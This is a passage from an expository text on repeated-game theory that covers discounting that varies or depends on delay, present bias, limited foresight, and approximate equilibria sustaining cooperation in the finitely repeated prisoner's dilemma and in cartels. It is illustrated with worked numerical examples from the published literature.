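where δ̄ is the average factor. The fraction on the right is the remaining-weight ratio for that round.

Two firms would each earn 1 per round at the monopoly price. If the discount factor is always 0.6, the ratio is 1.5 and the firms can charge that price in every round. If the factor is instead 0.3 or 0.9 with equal probability, the ratio is 0.75 or 2.25, which still averages 1.5. Each firm can then earn the full 1 in rounds with a factor of 0.9, but only 0.75 times its expected profit per round when the factor is 0.3. That expected profit is 0.8, so each firm can earn 0.6 in the rounds with the lower factor.

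Volatility has lowered profits without changing average patience. In patient rounds the firms have more incentive to collude than they need, but they can't turn the surplus into profits above the monopoly level. In impatient rounds they have too little and must cut prices. This lowers expected profits, so a firm has less to lose by cheating in any round. Dal Bó proves that collusive prices and profits generally rise with the level of the discount factor and fall with its volatility.

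In the prisoner's dilemma, the players cannot respond by cooperating a little less. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ann and Ben cannot both cooperate in a round with factor 0.3, because the ratio is only 0.75 and they need at least 1. In a round with factor 0.9, they can expect to cooperate in half of the later rounds, so the future at stake has half the weight of 2.25, or 1.125, which is just enough. They can therefore cooperate in about half of all rounds, whereas with a steady factor of 0.6 they could cooperate in all of them.

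Cooperation doesn't unravel here, even though the test keeps failing in some rounds. There are always later rounds in which players are patient enough to cooperate, and a player who defects today loses the cooperation in those rounds. In the ten-round game and in Benoît and Krishna's example with x = 5, the test fails in every round after a certain point, so players who reach that point have no future cooperation to lose.

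Players may also be unsure of the discount weights. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) explains that this does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma if players can see each other's moves. Cooperation can then rest on strict incentives, meaning that deviating makes a player worse off, and players only need to know that the discount factor is above some threshold. The paper notes that the analysis is easy to adapt to discount factors that change over time or at random.

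Precise weights matter more when the players see only a noisy signal of what happened. In one of the paper's examples, a public signal is high with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect. A defection therefore lowers the probability of a high signal by only 0.1 if the other player cooperates, but by 0.7 if the other player defects. Players can detect cheating more easily if they sometimes defect on purpose. But a player will choose at random only when exactly indifferent between the two moves, and that indifference requires future rewards tailored to the exact discount factor. An equilibrium that must hold for all high discount factors can't use this method. If each player sees only a private signal, and the signals are independent given the moves, permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome that holds for all high discount factors.

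Discount factors may depend on what the players do. Kochov and Song (2020), in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, consider players who become less patient the better off they are. Such players can gain by trading payoffs over time, with the more patient one giving up some now for more later. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, the best joint outcome may then be to take turns defecting, even though mutual cooperation is best in a single round. If players instead become more patient the better off they are, permanent mutual cooperation is the only fully efficient outcome that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain.

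### A step that moves with the player

With step-function discounting, the point at which the weights drop to zero can be a calendar date or a fixed distance ahead of the player. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, call the first "fixed lifetime" and the second "constant horizon" discounting. Suppose Ann always gives equal weight to the present round and the next H rounds, and none to anything later. With H = 9, she starts with the same weights as a player whose horizon is fixed at round 10, but the two soon differ:

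| Ann is now in | Rounds that count, fixed date N = 10 | Ratio | Rounds that count, moving step H = 9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 to 10 | 9 | 1 to 10 | 9 |
| Round 5 | 5 to 10 | 5 | 5 to 14 | 9 |
| Round 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 to 19 | 9 |

If the game has no end, the ratio for the moving step is H in every round. In the standard game, where the threshold is 1, grim trigger therefore sustains cooperation if H is at least 1. With H = 1, a player looks one round ahead and compares 3 + 3 for cooperating with 5 + 1 for defecting, so defecting brings no gain. With H = 2 or more, cooperating is strictly better. Benoît and Krishna's game with x = 5 has a threshold of 1.5, so H = 2 is enough. Players of that game who look only two rounds ahead can cooperate for ever, but players whose ratio is 16 in round 1 can't cooperate at all if it later declines towards 1.

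Backward induction cannot start here because a player in any round still cares about the nine rounds after it. In round 1, Ann's horizon ends at round 10, and she would like to defect in that round. As in the ten-round game, that plan is worth 32 to her, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. But when Ann reaches round 10, she cares about rounds 10 to 19. Defecting would now give her 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, and cooperating would give her 30, so she cooperates. Because the same comparison holds in every round, she never carries out her plan to defect nine rounds later.

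This only works if the game is endless or the players don't know that it will end. In a game with a known last round, the moving horizon eventually reaches that round, and Ann's ratio falls to 0 there, as any other player's would.

Putting off a planned action forever can also be harmful. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on, but can collect only once. An agent that counts only rewards at the present step and the next one always prefers to wait for the slightly larger reward. One step later it faces a similar choice and waits again, so it never collects. With geometric discounting at 0.9, the best plan is to wait two steps and take 3/4, and the agent carries it out. An agent with a fixed last step waits until that step and collects then. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Ann keeps postponing a betrayal,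 so both players benefit.

### Time consistency

A player is time-consistent if the plan that looks best now will still look best later, provided nothing unexpected happens. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds in every decision problem only if the weights a player gives to the remaining rounds stay in the same proportions. If round 20 counts twice as much as round 21 when seen from round 1, it must also count twice as much when seen from round 19. Otherwise, the player would change their mind about some possible choice between a smaller reward at one date and a larger reward at another.

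Any list of weights attached to numbered rounds passes this test, because the proportions between the rounds never change. A step with a fixed date passes, and so do weights that fall as a power of the round number, such as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Under such power discounting, players become more far-sighted as they go on. With these weights, the remaining-weight ratio is only 0.64 in round 1, but it is 1.58 in round 2 and 9.5 in round 10. In the standard game, Ann and Ben could not both cooperate in round 1, but they could in every later round. With a deadline, the difficulty comes at the end instead.

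The test is much harder to pass if the weights depend only on how far away a round is, as they do for the moving step. Write d(0) for the weight of the present round, d(1) for the next, and so on. From round 1, rounds 2, 3 and 4 have weights d(1), d(2) and d(3). From round 2, the same rounds have weights d(0), d(1) and d(2). For the proportions to match, d(1) must be some constant times d(0), d(2) the same constant times d(1), and so on. This is geometric discounting, with the constant as δ, so geometric weights are the only time-consistent weights that depend on delay alone. Robert Strotz first proved the result for continuous time in 1955.

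People's preferences often fail this test. Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which many people prefer 50 dollars in three years and three weeks to 20 dollars in three years, but prefer 20 dollars now to 50 dollars in three weeks. In both cases the larger sum comes three weeks later. If these people could choose again after three years, many would switch to the 20 dollars.

### Each round's self as a separate player

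If Ann's preferences change from round to round, it is no longer obvious what counts as a best reply for her. The usual solution treats her as a different player, or "self", in each round. These selves share her payoffs but weigh them from their own position in time. Each self controls only the move in its own round and takes the strategies of all later selves as given.

A set of strategies is a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium if no self, after any history, can gain by changing its own move. In an endless game with a moving step, grim trigger satisfies this definition whenever H is at least 1. The Ann of round 1 would like the Ann of round 10 to defect, but cannot make her do it.

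*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) applies the same approach to a single decision-maker in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions bring rewards and affect the situations it faces next. At each step, the agent discounts its whole future geometrically, but the factor may change from step to step. In the paper's example, an agent can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With a factor of 0.95, it prefers to wait, because the larger reward is worth 104.5 when compared with the 100. If its factor drops to 0.75 one step later, the larger reward is worth only 82.5, and the agent changes its plan.

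Lattimore and Hutter had proved that an equilibrium between the selves always exists, but their proof gives no method for finding one. Gan and colleagues give a constructive proof for discount factors that converge to a limit, provided the limit avoids certain exceptional values. They also show that, although a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time when the factor is constant, deciding whether a given first action belongs to any equilibrium when the factors change is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. An approximate equilibrium, in which each self only has to come within ε of its best discounted reward, exists under weaker assumptions, and the paper gives an algorithm for finding one.

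### Present bias

Preferences like those in the money experiment give extra weight to the present. Economists often model them with the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where β is less than 1. β multiplies the ordinary geometric weight of every future round, so the largest drop comes between now and the next round. *Repeated games with present-biased preferences* (Chade, Prokopovych and Smith, 2008) studies infinitely repeated games between players with these preferences.

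The remaining-weight ratio is now βδ/(1 − δ) in every round. With δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, it is 4.5, half of what it would be without the bias, and grim trigger still easily sustains cooperation in the standard game. With δ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 0.75 and grim trigger fails, though it would work without the bias. Chade and colleagues define an effective discount factor, the δ at which a geometric discounter would have the same ratio. For δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, it is about 0.82.

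For permanent mutual cooperation, a present-biased player behaves exactly like a geometric discounter with this effective factor. For other arrangements, the bias does more harm than the effective factor reflects. Chade and colleagues prove that if β falls and δ rises just enough to keep the effective factor constant, the set of equilibrium payoffs shrinks or stays the same.

Taking turns in the standard game shows how this can happen. A geometric discounter with δ = 1/4 has a ratio of 1/3 and is just willing to accept 0 now in return for 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. A present-biased player with δ = 3/4 and β = 1/9 also has a ratio of 1/3, but values those promised payoffs at only 0.95, compared with 1.33 for defecting for ever. The players differ because the first 5 arrives in the next round, which carries three quarters of the geometric discounter's total future weight but only a quarter of the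 present-biased player's.

Present bias can also create conflict between a player's present and future selves. Chade and colleagues give an example with β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7, in which a player is supposed to defect against a cooperator in each of the first two rounds. If he cooperates in the second round instead, the strategies prescribe mutual cooperation from then on. When the second round comes, he prefers the immediate gain from defecting, so the strategies are a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium. In the first round, however, he would rather have his next self cooperate, which would raise his normalised payoff from about 1.27 to 1.33.

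The conflict arises only because the strategies reward a deviation. If the strategies punish a deviation with permanent defection instead, the player's selves agree. Chade and colleagues prove that every path of play in a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium can also arise from strategies that never reward deviations, and that under such strategies no self would want to change a later self's move. A gain now always tempts a present-biased player more than the same gain in a future round, so a player who isn't tempted to defect in any current round won't want to plan a later defection either.

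This reasoning requires a bias towards the present. The paper notes that it fails when β is greater than 1. It also fails for the moving step. Grim trigger punishes Ann for every defection, yet she always wants her later self to defect at the edge of her horizon, so her plans are less patient than her actions turn out to be.

### Harsher and milder punishments

Obara and Park (2015), in *Repeated Games with General Discounting*, allow any positive weights that depend on delay, so they can compare present bias with its opposite, future bias. When a round arrives, a future-biased player gives the distant future more weight relative to that round than they did when planning for it earlier. The moving step has this property, though it is strictly a limiting case of their model because its weights eventually become zero. They study equilibria in which all players act alike, in symmetric games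 with a continuous range of actions, such as firms choosing how much to produce.

In the best equilibrium, players take the same action in every round, whatever the bias, just as under geometric discounting. The bias affects the worst punishment players can impose on each other. With future bias, this is a "stick-and-carrot" punishment, in which one or more very bad rounds are followed by a return to good ones. With present bias, the worst punishment can be more complicated and may have to cycle. Under geometric discounting, no equilibrium can hold players below the payoff they can guarantee themselves. For some classes of weights, future bias allows punishments below that payoff, while present bias keeps even the worst punishment above it.

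The standard game with H = 1 shows how a punishment can go below the guaranteed payoff of 1. Suppose that whenever Ann defects, she has to cooperate in the next round while Ben defects, after which both return to cooperation. If she refuses, the punishment starts again. If Ann defects, she counts 5 now and 0 in the next round, a total of 5, compared with 6 for cooperating. So she strictly prefers to cooperate, whereas grim trigger left her indifferent.

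Ann will also accept the punishment when it comes. By then she can see one round further, and she compares 0 + 3 for accepting it with 1 + 0 for refusing. When she decides whether to defect, she sees the bad round but not the good round that follows it. She could avoid the payoff of 0 only by committing in advance to refuse, which she can't do.

A player with present bias gives the bad and good rounds of a punishment their ordinary relative weights while the punishment is still in the future. Once it starts, the bad round is in the present and counts for more, so the player is less willing to go through with it. Punishments must therefore be milder for players to accept them, which makes them less effective as threats.

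### Limited foresight

A moving step can describe what players are able to predict as well as what they care about. In Jehiel (1995), *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, two players take turns to move in an endless game. Each chooses actions to maximise their average payoff over a fixed number of coming rounds, and in equilibrium their forecasts for those rounds are correct. This is a moving step with equal weights, though one player may look further ahead than the other. With finitely many actions, such an equilibrium always exists, and play eventually cycles. The set of equilibria does not depend on how much of the past the players can remember.

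Players who know their foresight is limited might still have a vague idea of what comes later. Jehiel (1998), in *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting*, models this vagueness as a random element in how players evaluate their choices. The players forecast correctly up to their horizon and discount future payoffs in the usual way. Jehiel applies the model to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and suggests that limited forecasting may make cooperation easier to sustain, contrary to standard theory. Jehiel (2001), in *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, characterises all the equilibria of this kind.

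These models differ from the simple moving step with grim trigger, which makes cooperation possible but leaves permanent defection as an equilibrium too. A short moving horizon removes the unravelling argument against cooperation, but it gives players no reason to expect each other to cooperate.

Limited foresight can matter even in a game that ends. Heller (2015) analyses a repeated prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length in which players differ in how early they learn when it will end. Each player also has some chance of observing how far ahead the opponent can see. If that chance is not too close to 0 or 1, there is an evolutionarily stable mixture of players who look one step ahead and players who look three steps ahead, meaning that a small group with a different strategy can't spread once the mixture is established. These players cooperate fully early in the game and stop only after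 they learn when it will end. No other stable mixture produces full early cooperation. Players with more foresight could defect earlier, but they don't take over the population.

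## Approximate equilibria in long finite games

In the game of ten million rounds, a possible gain of 2 points on a total of 30 million is enough to rule out cooperation. The weaker concept of ε-equilibrium allows such gains. An ε-equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. If this holds after every history, the strategies are a perfect ε-equilibrium. When ε = 0, these are Nash equilibrium and subgame-perfect equilibrium, respectively.

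A value of ε must be stated either as a total over the game or as an average per round. Suppose that all rounds have equal weight. If ε is 1 point in total, the 2-point gain from defecting in the last round exceeds it, so two grim-trigger players are not in ε-equilibrium, however long the game is. If ε is 1 point per round on average, they are in ε-equilibrium whenever the game has at least two rounds.

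### Firms that settle for almost the best reply

The economist Roy Radner used this idea to explain how a cartel could survive in an industry with a known end. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, Radner (1980) studied a fixed number of firms that meet in the same market for a finite number of periods. Each period follows Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which firms sell an identical product, each chooses how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. The firms would all earn more if they all produced less, but each would rather produce more while the others hold back.

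Radner assumed that firms are satisfied to get close to their best replies. He showed that if the industry's lifetime is long compared with the number of firms, there are approximate equilibria in which the cartel lasts for any given number of periods. He also showed that if the number of firms is large compared with the lifetime, every approximate equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome, in which no firm can influence the price.

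A simple case shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose that the price is 1 minus total output, that production costs nothing, and that n firms share the monopoly output equally for N periods. If one firm switches to its best reply in the last period, its total profit rises by a fraction

(n − 1)²/(4nN)

which is roughly n/(4N) when n is large. With two firms and ten periods, the increase is 1.25 per cent, and a firm might well not bother. With a hundred firms and ten periods, it is 245 per cent. Each firm's share of the cartel profit is then so small that a single period of overproduction earns about 25 times as much as a normal period.

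The usual defence of ε-equilibrium is that real decision-makers have limited time and ability to calculate. A manager may reasonably stop looking for a better reply when the possible improvement is around 1 per cent.

### The last-round gain in the prisoner's dilemma

In the standard game with equal weights, a player who deviates from grim trigger after any history gains at most 2 points, the gain from defecting only in the last round. If Ann averages her payoffs over all N rounds, this gain is 2/N. With ε = 0.05 on this average scale, two grim-trigger players are therefore in perfect ε-equilibrium if the game has at least 40 rounds. At N = 40, Ann averages 3 by cooperating throughout and 3.05 by defecting only in the last round.

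Geometric weights with a cut-off make the gain look much smaller. With δ = 0.9 and N = 40, the last round has a weight of 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016, and the weights of all 40 rounds add up to about 9.85. Defecting in round 40 thus raises the normalised payoff by

2 × 0.0164/9.85 ≈ 0.0033

A tolerance of 0.05 already admits grim trigger at N = 17.

| Number of rounds | Gain per round, equal weights | Normalised gain, δ = 0.9 |
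|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.0033 |
| 80 | 0.025 | 0.00005 |

With equal weights, a longer game reduces the gain only by spreading it over more rounds, so doubling the length halves the gain. With geometric weights, the sum of the weights hardly changes between 40 and 80 rounds, rising from 9.85 to just under 10. But each additional round multiplies the weight of the last round by 0.9, so 40 additional rounds shrink that weight by a factor of about 68.

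The gain is smaller with geometric weights because a player in round 1 values 2 points in round 40 at only 0.03 points, not because the threat works better. The threat fails in the last two rounds, one more than with equal weights.

### The same choice seen from the last round

When Ann reaches round 40, she chooses between 3 points and 5, rather than between averages of 3 and 3.05. No later round can change the comparison, so following grim trigger means giving up 40 per cent of what she could still get.

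Benoît and Krishna point out that in a long game, a gain can be small on average but large in total. They therefore also consider strategies where nobody can gain more than a fixed total, Ω, by deviating, however long the game lasts. This resolves the problem with averages, but they acknowledge that a loss within the limit may still be large compared with what remains near the end. For example, a loss of two points is small relative to a game worth 120, but not relative to a round worth at most 5.

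With discounting, the effect can be extreme. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, call Radner's concept an "ex ante" perfect ε-equilibrium because it discounts every gain back to the start of the game. In one of their examples, a single player can end the game in any period and lose 1, or let it continue and lose nothing. Ending the game is never sensible, but with δ = 0.9, a loss of 1 incurred 29 periods ahead is worth less than 0.05 at the start. For ε = 0.05, letting the game run for 29 periods and then ending it is therefore an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium.

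A second difficulty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is that Ann's calculation assumes Ben will follow grim trigger to the end. If she looks ahead, she can see that he too would gain 2 points by defecting in the last round. In an earlier version of the paper, Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002) consider two ways to defend her calculation. Perhaps players fail to look ahead, but then it is odd that they can compute the payoffs of whole strategies so precisely. Or perhaps they choose strategies at the start and can't change them later, but then it is hard to see why it should matter whether the strategies make sense after every history.

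### Measuring a gain when the player can take it

Mailath and colleagues propose a stricter definition. In a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history, where the gain is measured as the player values it at that moment. The current round has a weight of 1, and later rounds are weighted relative to it.

Every contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium is also an ex ante one, since discounting a gain back to the start never increases it. The two concepts coincide when there is no discounting, and also when ε = 0, where both are subgame perfection.

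In the standard game, grim trigger passes the contemporaneous test only if ε is at least 2 points, whatever the game's length or the discount factor. Mailath and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always gains exactly 1 point in the current round, and find that only permanent defection passes this test when ε is below 1. By contrast, grim trigger passes the ex ante test for any positive ε if the game is long enough and players are patient enough for the threat to deter defection before the last round.

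These results use total payoffs. If the players normalise payoffs, the outcome depends on the divisor. Here is the gain from defecting in the last of 40 rounds:

| Measure of the gain | Equal weights | Geometric, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, valued in round 1 | 2 | 0.033 |
| Divided by the sum of all weights, valued in round 1 | 0.05 | 0.0033 |
| Total, valued in round 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Divided by the sum of all weights, valued in round 40 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
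| Average over the rounds still to come, valued in round 40 | 2 | 2 |

With equal weights, a point is worth the same in round 40 as in round 1, so the contemporaneous test changes nothing if Ann keeps dividing by 40, and grim trigger still passes at ε = 0.05. With geometric weights, the test counts the gain of 2 in round 40 at full size, while the weights sum to only 9.85. The normalised gain rises from 0.0033 to 0.20, and it stays above 0.2 however long the game is. The apparent advantage of geometric weights therefore comes entirely from discounting the last round's gain back to round 1.

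Dividing by 40 in round 40 is hard to defend, because 39 of those rounds are over. According to Mailath and colleagues, Radner also considered a version in which players average only over the current and future rounds. Grim trigger fails this test in the last round, but players can follow it up to an earlier round and defect in every round after that. In the last cooperative round, defecting gains 2 points, averaged over the rounds that remain, so with ε = 0.05 at least 40 rounds must remain, including the current one. Ann and Ben can therefore cooperate for the first 61 rounds of a 100-round game and defect for the final 39, but in a 40-round game they can cooperate only in the first round.

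The contemporaneous test is useful to an analyst who isn't sure of the players' exact payoffs. Mailath and colleagues show that a set of strategies passes the test if changing payoffs by at most ε/2 would make the strategies an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium. For strategies without random moves, the converse also holds. To make grim trigger an exact equilibrium in the standard game, the analyst could raise the last-round payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 and lower the last-round temptation payoff from 5 to 4. Each change is 1 point, or half the required ε of 2, but together they remove the temptation that makes the last round a prisoner's dilemma. Changing payoffs by a few hundredths of a point would not make last-round cooperation part of an exact equilibrium, even though the ex ante test may require a tolerance of only 0.0033.

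The stricter definition doesn't explain why Ann wouldn't defect if she can calculate that defecting would gain her exactly ε. Mailath and colleagues consider whether evolution or imitation might eliminate large mistakes while leaving small ones. They doubt that this supports their definition, because such processes would act on payoffs from the whole game rather than on the size of a gain measured in the round when it arises. The contemporaneous test is therefore more convincing as a way of allowing for uncertain payoffs than as a description of players who don't fully optimise.

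### Cooperation with smaller tolerances

There are less demanding ways to cooperate before a deadline than grim trigger. Suppose Ann and Ben play 20 rounds. They both cooperate for 18 rounds, then Ben cooperates alone in round 19 and Ann cooperates alone in round 20. If either departs from this plan, both defect until the end. If both follow it, each gets 18 × 3 + 5 + 0 = 59 points.

Ben has no reason to defect in round 19, because he would get 1 in each of the last two rounds instead of 0 and then 5. Defecting in round 18 would give either player 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 instead of 8. Only Ann can gain by deviating. She gains 1 point if she defects in the last round, when Ben also defects. The plan is therefore a perfect ε-equilibrium with a tolerance of 1 point in total, or 0.05 per round on average. Grim trigger would need 40 rounds to meet the same average tolerance.

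Without random moves, nobody can cooperate if the total tolerance is below 1. As in the proof for exact Nash equilibria, the last player to cooperate could gain at least 1 point by defecting instead.

Benoît and Krishna prove a folk theorem with limits on both the average and the total amount that players forgo. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a single total tolerance Ω works for every average tolerance ε, however small. If the game is long enough and the players are patient enough, perfect approximate equilibria within both tolerances can come as close as one likes to any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least 1. The players can thus sustain unequal payoffs as well as mutual cooperation, and the total amount they forgo doesn't have to grow with the length of the game.

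The tolerance helps by giving the players more than one way to finish. In an exact equilibrium, they must defect throughout the final rounds, so they have nothing to threaten each other with. With some tolerance, they can cooperate a little at the end, but only if everyone has behaved until then. The prospect of losing that cooperation deters defection shortly before the end, and ordinary punishments deter it in earlier rounds.

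A result that Benoît and Krishna credit to Chou and Geanakoplos (1988) goes further. If players can vary their moves continuously and the stage game has an inefficient equilibrium, any positive total tolerance is enough for a folk theorem. The restraint game shows how little is needed. A player who chooses restraint a loses a² and gives the other player a, and the best joint choice is a = 0.5. Suppose that the total tolerance is 0.01 and that any deviation ends all restraint:

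- In the last round, each player can choose a restraint of 0.1. It costs the player 0.01, which is exactly the tolerance, and the other player's restraint brings 0.1, so each is 0.09 better off than with no restraint.
- In the round before, a player who deviates loses that 0.09. Restraint can therefore cost up to 0.10, which allows a level of about 0.32. Over the last two rounds together, each player is now about 0.31 better off.
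- Two rounds before the last, the best level of 0.5 costs only 0.25, which is less than the 0.31 at stake. The players can sustain it there and in every earlier round.

With a tolerance of one hundredth of a point, the players therefore give up some restraint only in the last two rounds, however long the game is.

The prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, so a player who cooperates in the last round loses at least 1 point. But a player can also cooperate with a small probability. In Benoît and Krishna's basic model, players can observe these probabilities, which is equivalent to counting every mixture of moves as a move. The probability then works like a level of restraint, and the Chou–Geanakoplos result covers the prisoner's dilemma too.

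With a total tolerance of 0.01, each player can cooperate with a probability of about 1 per cent in the last round. A player loses about 0.01 points by doing this and gains about 0.04 from the other's 1 per cent chance of cooperating. This net gain of about 0.03, added to the tolerance, lets each player lose about 0.04 in the round before, which allows a probability of nearly 4 per cent. The same reasoning allows increasingly high probabilities in earlier rounds, so Ann and Ben can cooperate with certainty until five rounds remain, and then with probabilities of about 84, 39, 13, 4 and 1 per cent.

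This arrangement requires the players to be able to check each other's probabilities, for example with a randomising device whose settings both can see. If Ann is supposed to cooperate with a probability of 4 per cent and she defects, Ben can't tell from her move whether she followed the plan. Benoît and Krishna, in a 1996 version of their paper, state that their results still hold when players can observe only the actual moves. This covers games like the restraint game, where the level of restraint is itself a visible move, but the arrangement still fails in the prisoner's dilemma if the probabilities are hidden.

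Cooperating lowers a player's payoff in that round by at least 1 point. A player will accept this loss only if later cooperation makes up for nearly all of it, or if the player cooperates so rarely that the expected loss stays within the tolerance. In the last round, a tolerance of 0.01 limits the probability of cooperation to about 1 per cent. The prospect of that cooperation can reward a player for cooperating in the round before by at most about 0.04 points, far less than the 1 point lost. The probability of cooperation in that earlier round must therefore also stay close to 1 per cent, and the two rounds share the same total tolerance.

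Repeating this calculation for earlier rounds never loosens the limit by much. With a total tolerance of 0.01 and only the moves visible, each player's chance of ever cooperating is little more than 1 per cent, however long the game is. Randomised cooperation can therefore be sustained at a tolerance far too small for grim trigger, but only if the players can observe the randomising itself.

Even when the probabilities are visible, the loss is small only before the randomising device has produced its result. If the device tells Ann to cooperate in the last round, she can gain at least 1 point by ignoring it, which is a hundred times the tolerance. Her expected loss beforehand is small because it is averaged over the device's possible results, as the earlier loss was averaged over rounds. Mailath and colleagues make the related observation that a strategy giving a small probability to a very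 bad move can be an ε-equilibrium without being an exact equilibrium of any game with nearby payoffs, because no small change in payoffs would make that move worth choosing.

### Punishments that end

Under grim trigger, a single mistaken defection early in a long game prevents nearly all the cooperation that was possible. *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) studies a more forgiving strategy, called limited retaliation, for players who may differ in patience and in how much they gain from defecting. Both players cooperate until one defects, then both defect for a set number of rounds and return to cooperation. After a second defection, or if both defect in the same round at the start, they defect until the end.

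The punishment must last long enough that the defector gains nothing overall from defecting, but end early enough that the other player prefers renewed cooperation to defecting immediately. The minimum length therefore depends on the defector's patience and temptation to defect, while the maximum depends on the other player's patience and temptation and on how much of the game is left.

Write a for the payoff from mutual cooperation, d for mutual defection, b for defecting against a cooperator and δ for a player's discount factor. For each player, Parilina and colleagues define a number M, which simplifies to

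M = log_δ [1 − (1 − δ)(b − d)/(a − d)]

If Ann is the first to defect, in round t of an N-round game, the length m of her punishment must satisfy

M(Ann) − 1 ≤ m ≤ N − t − M(Ben)

Here M − 1 is the number of future rounds of cooperation (not necessarily an integer) that a player must stand to lose for defecting to be unprofitable. This number is higher if the player is less patient, because later losses then count for less, or if the temptation b or the mutual defection payoff d is larger. Each of these changes lengthens the minimum punishment for that player and shortens the maximum punishment for the other.

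In one of the paper's examples, the game has 20 rounds. In each round, a player gets 10 points for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 15 for defecting against a cooperator and 1 for cooperating against a defector. Let Ann be the patient player, with δ = 0.9, and Ben the impatient one, with δ = 0.45. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 5 points, then loses 7 in each round of punishment. Ann values a loss of 7 in the next round at 6.3, so one round of punishment is enough to deter her. Ben values the same loss at only 3.15, and two rounds of punishment at about 4.6. Deterring him takes three rounds, which he values at about 5.2.

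| Round of the first defection | Possible punishments for Ann | Possible punishments for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 15 rounds | 3 to 17 rounds |
| 2 | 1 to 14 rounds | 3 to 16 rounds |
| 15 | 1 round | 3 rounds |
| 16 or later | none | none |

The punishments differ in length, but round 15 is the last round in which either player's defection can be forgiven. If Ann defects in round 15, both players defect in round 16 and return to cooperation in round 17. Three rounds remain after that, just enough to keep Ben from defecting in round 17. If Ben defects in round 15, his punishment lasts through round 18. Cooperation resumes in round 19, and the one round after that is enough to keep Ann from defecting. After a defection in round 16 or later, too little time remains to restore cooperation, so both players defect until the end.

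Even with forgiveness, either player can gain 5 points by defecting in round 20 after 19 rounds of cooperation, so the contemporaneous test requires a tolerance of 5. The ex ante test discounts that gain to round 1, where it is worth 0.9¹⁹ × 5, or about 0.675 points, to Ann and about a millionth of a point to Ben. The ex ante tolerance therefore only has to be 0.675. Ann's gain determines it because she is more patient, although her patience also makes her easier to deter in every earlier round.

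Grim trigger would need the same tolerances in this game, but limited retaliation does better when a player makes a mistake. If Ann accidentally defects in round 1, a one-round punishment lowers each player's undiscounted total by 7 points, while permanent defection would lower it by 133.

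## Which equilibria survive as the horizon grows

Two grim-trigger players can be in ε-equilibrium in a game with a fixed deadline if the game is long enough for the given tolerance ε. As the game lengthens and ε shrinks towards zero, whether their cooperation survives depends on which limit is taken first or, if both change together, on which changes faster.

### Longer games and smaller tolerances

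Suppose Ann and Ben accept an average loss of up to 0.05 per round. In a game of N rounds, the average gain from deviating from grim trigger is 2/N per round, so grim trigger is an approximate equilibrium whenever the game lasts at least 40 rounds.

If the length instead stays at 40 rounds and the tolerance ε shrinks, grim trigger stops being a perfect ε-equilibrium as soon as ε is below 0.05. The plan in which each player cooperates alone in one of the last two rounds remains one until ε falls below 0.025. Below that, permanent defection is the only perfect ε-equilibrium without random moves.

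The same happens in every finite game. Mailath and colleagues prove that once ε is small enough, the perfect ε-equilibria in pure strategies are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. A finite game has finitely many pure strategies, so there is a smallest positive amount a player could gain by deviating. When ε is below that amount, no strategy profile that leaves a player a profitable deviation in any subgame can be a perfect ε-equilibrium. In the standard game payoffs are whole numbers, so the smallest possible gain is 1 point in total, or 1/N on average.

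The result therefore depends on the order of the limits. Benoît and Krishna prove a folk theorem for approximate equilibria in which the tolerance stays fixed while the game gets longer and the players more patient, and only then goes to zero. The players can then approach any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least 1. If the tolerance goes to zero first, at each length separately, only the payoffs of 1 each remain, however long the game then becomes.

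If the tolerance shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, which equilibria survive depends on how fast it shrinks. With a tolerance of 1/√N, grim trigger is an approximate equilibrium in every game of at least four rounds. With a tolerance of 1/N², pure strategies allow only permanent defection in every game of at least two rounds.

### Cooperation without a threat

Under grim trigger, the average gain per round from the best deviation shrinks as the game gets longer, because the total gain stays at 2 points. Without a threat, the total gain can grow with the game. Suppose Ann and Ben both cooperate in the first tenth of the rounds and then defect, whatever the other does. Ann can gain 2 points in each cooperative round by defecting, which is 20 points in a game of 100 rounds and 2,000 points in a game of 10,000. Her average gain is 0.2 per round in both games. If they cooperate unconditionally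 for a fraction q of the rounds, the average gain is 2q at every length. These strategies are therefore an approximate equilibrium only with a tolerance of at least 2q, and they get no closer to an exact equilibrium as the game gets longer.

| Both players' strategy, equal weights | Total gain from deviating | Average gain | Average gain as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2/N | goes to 0 |
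| Cooperate unconditionally in the first five rounds, then defect | 10 | 10/N | goes to 0 |
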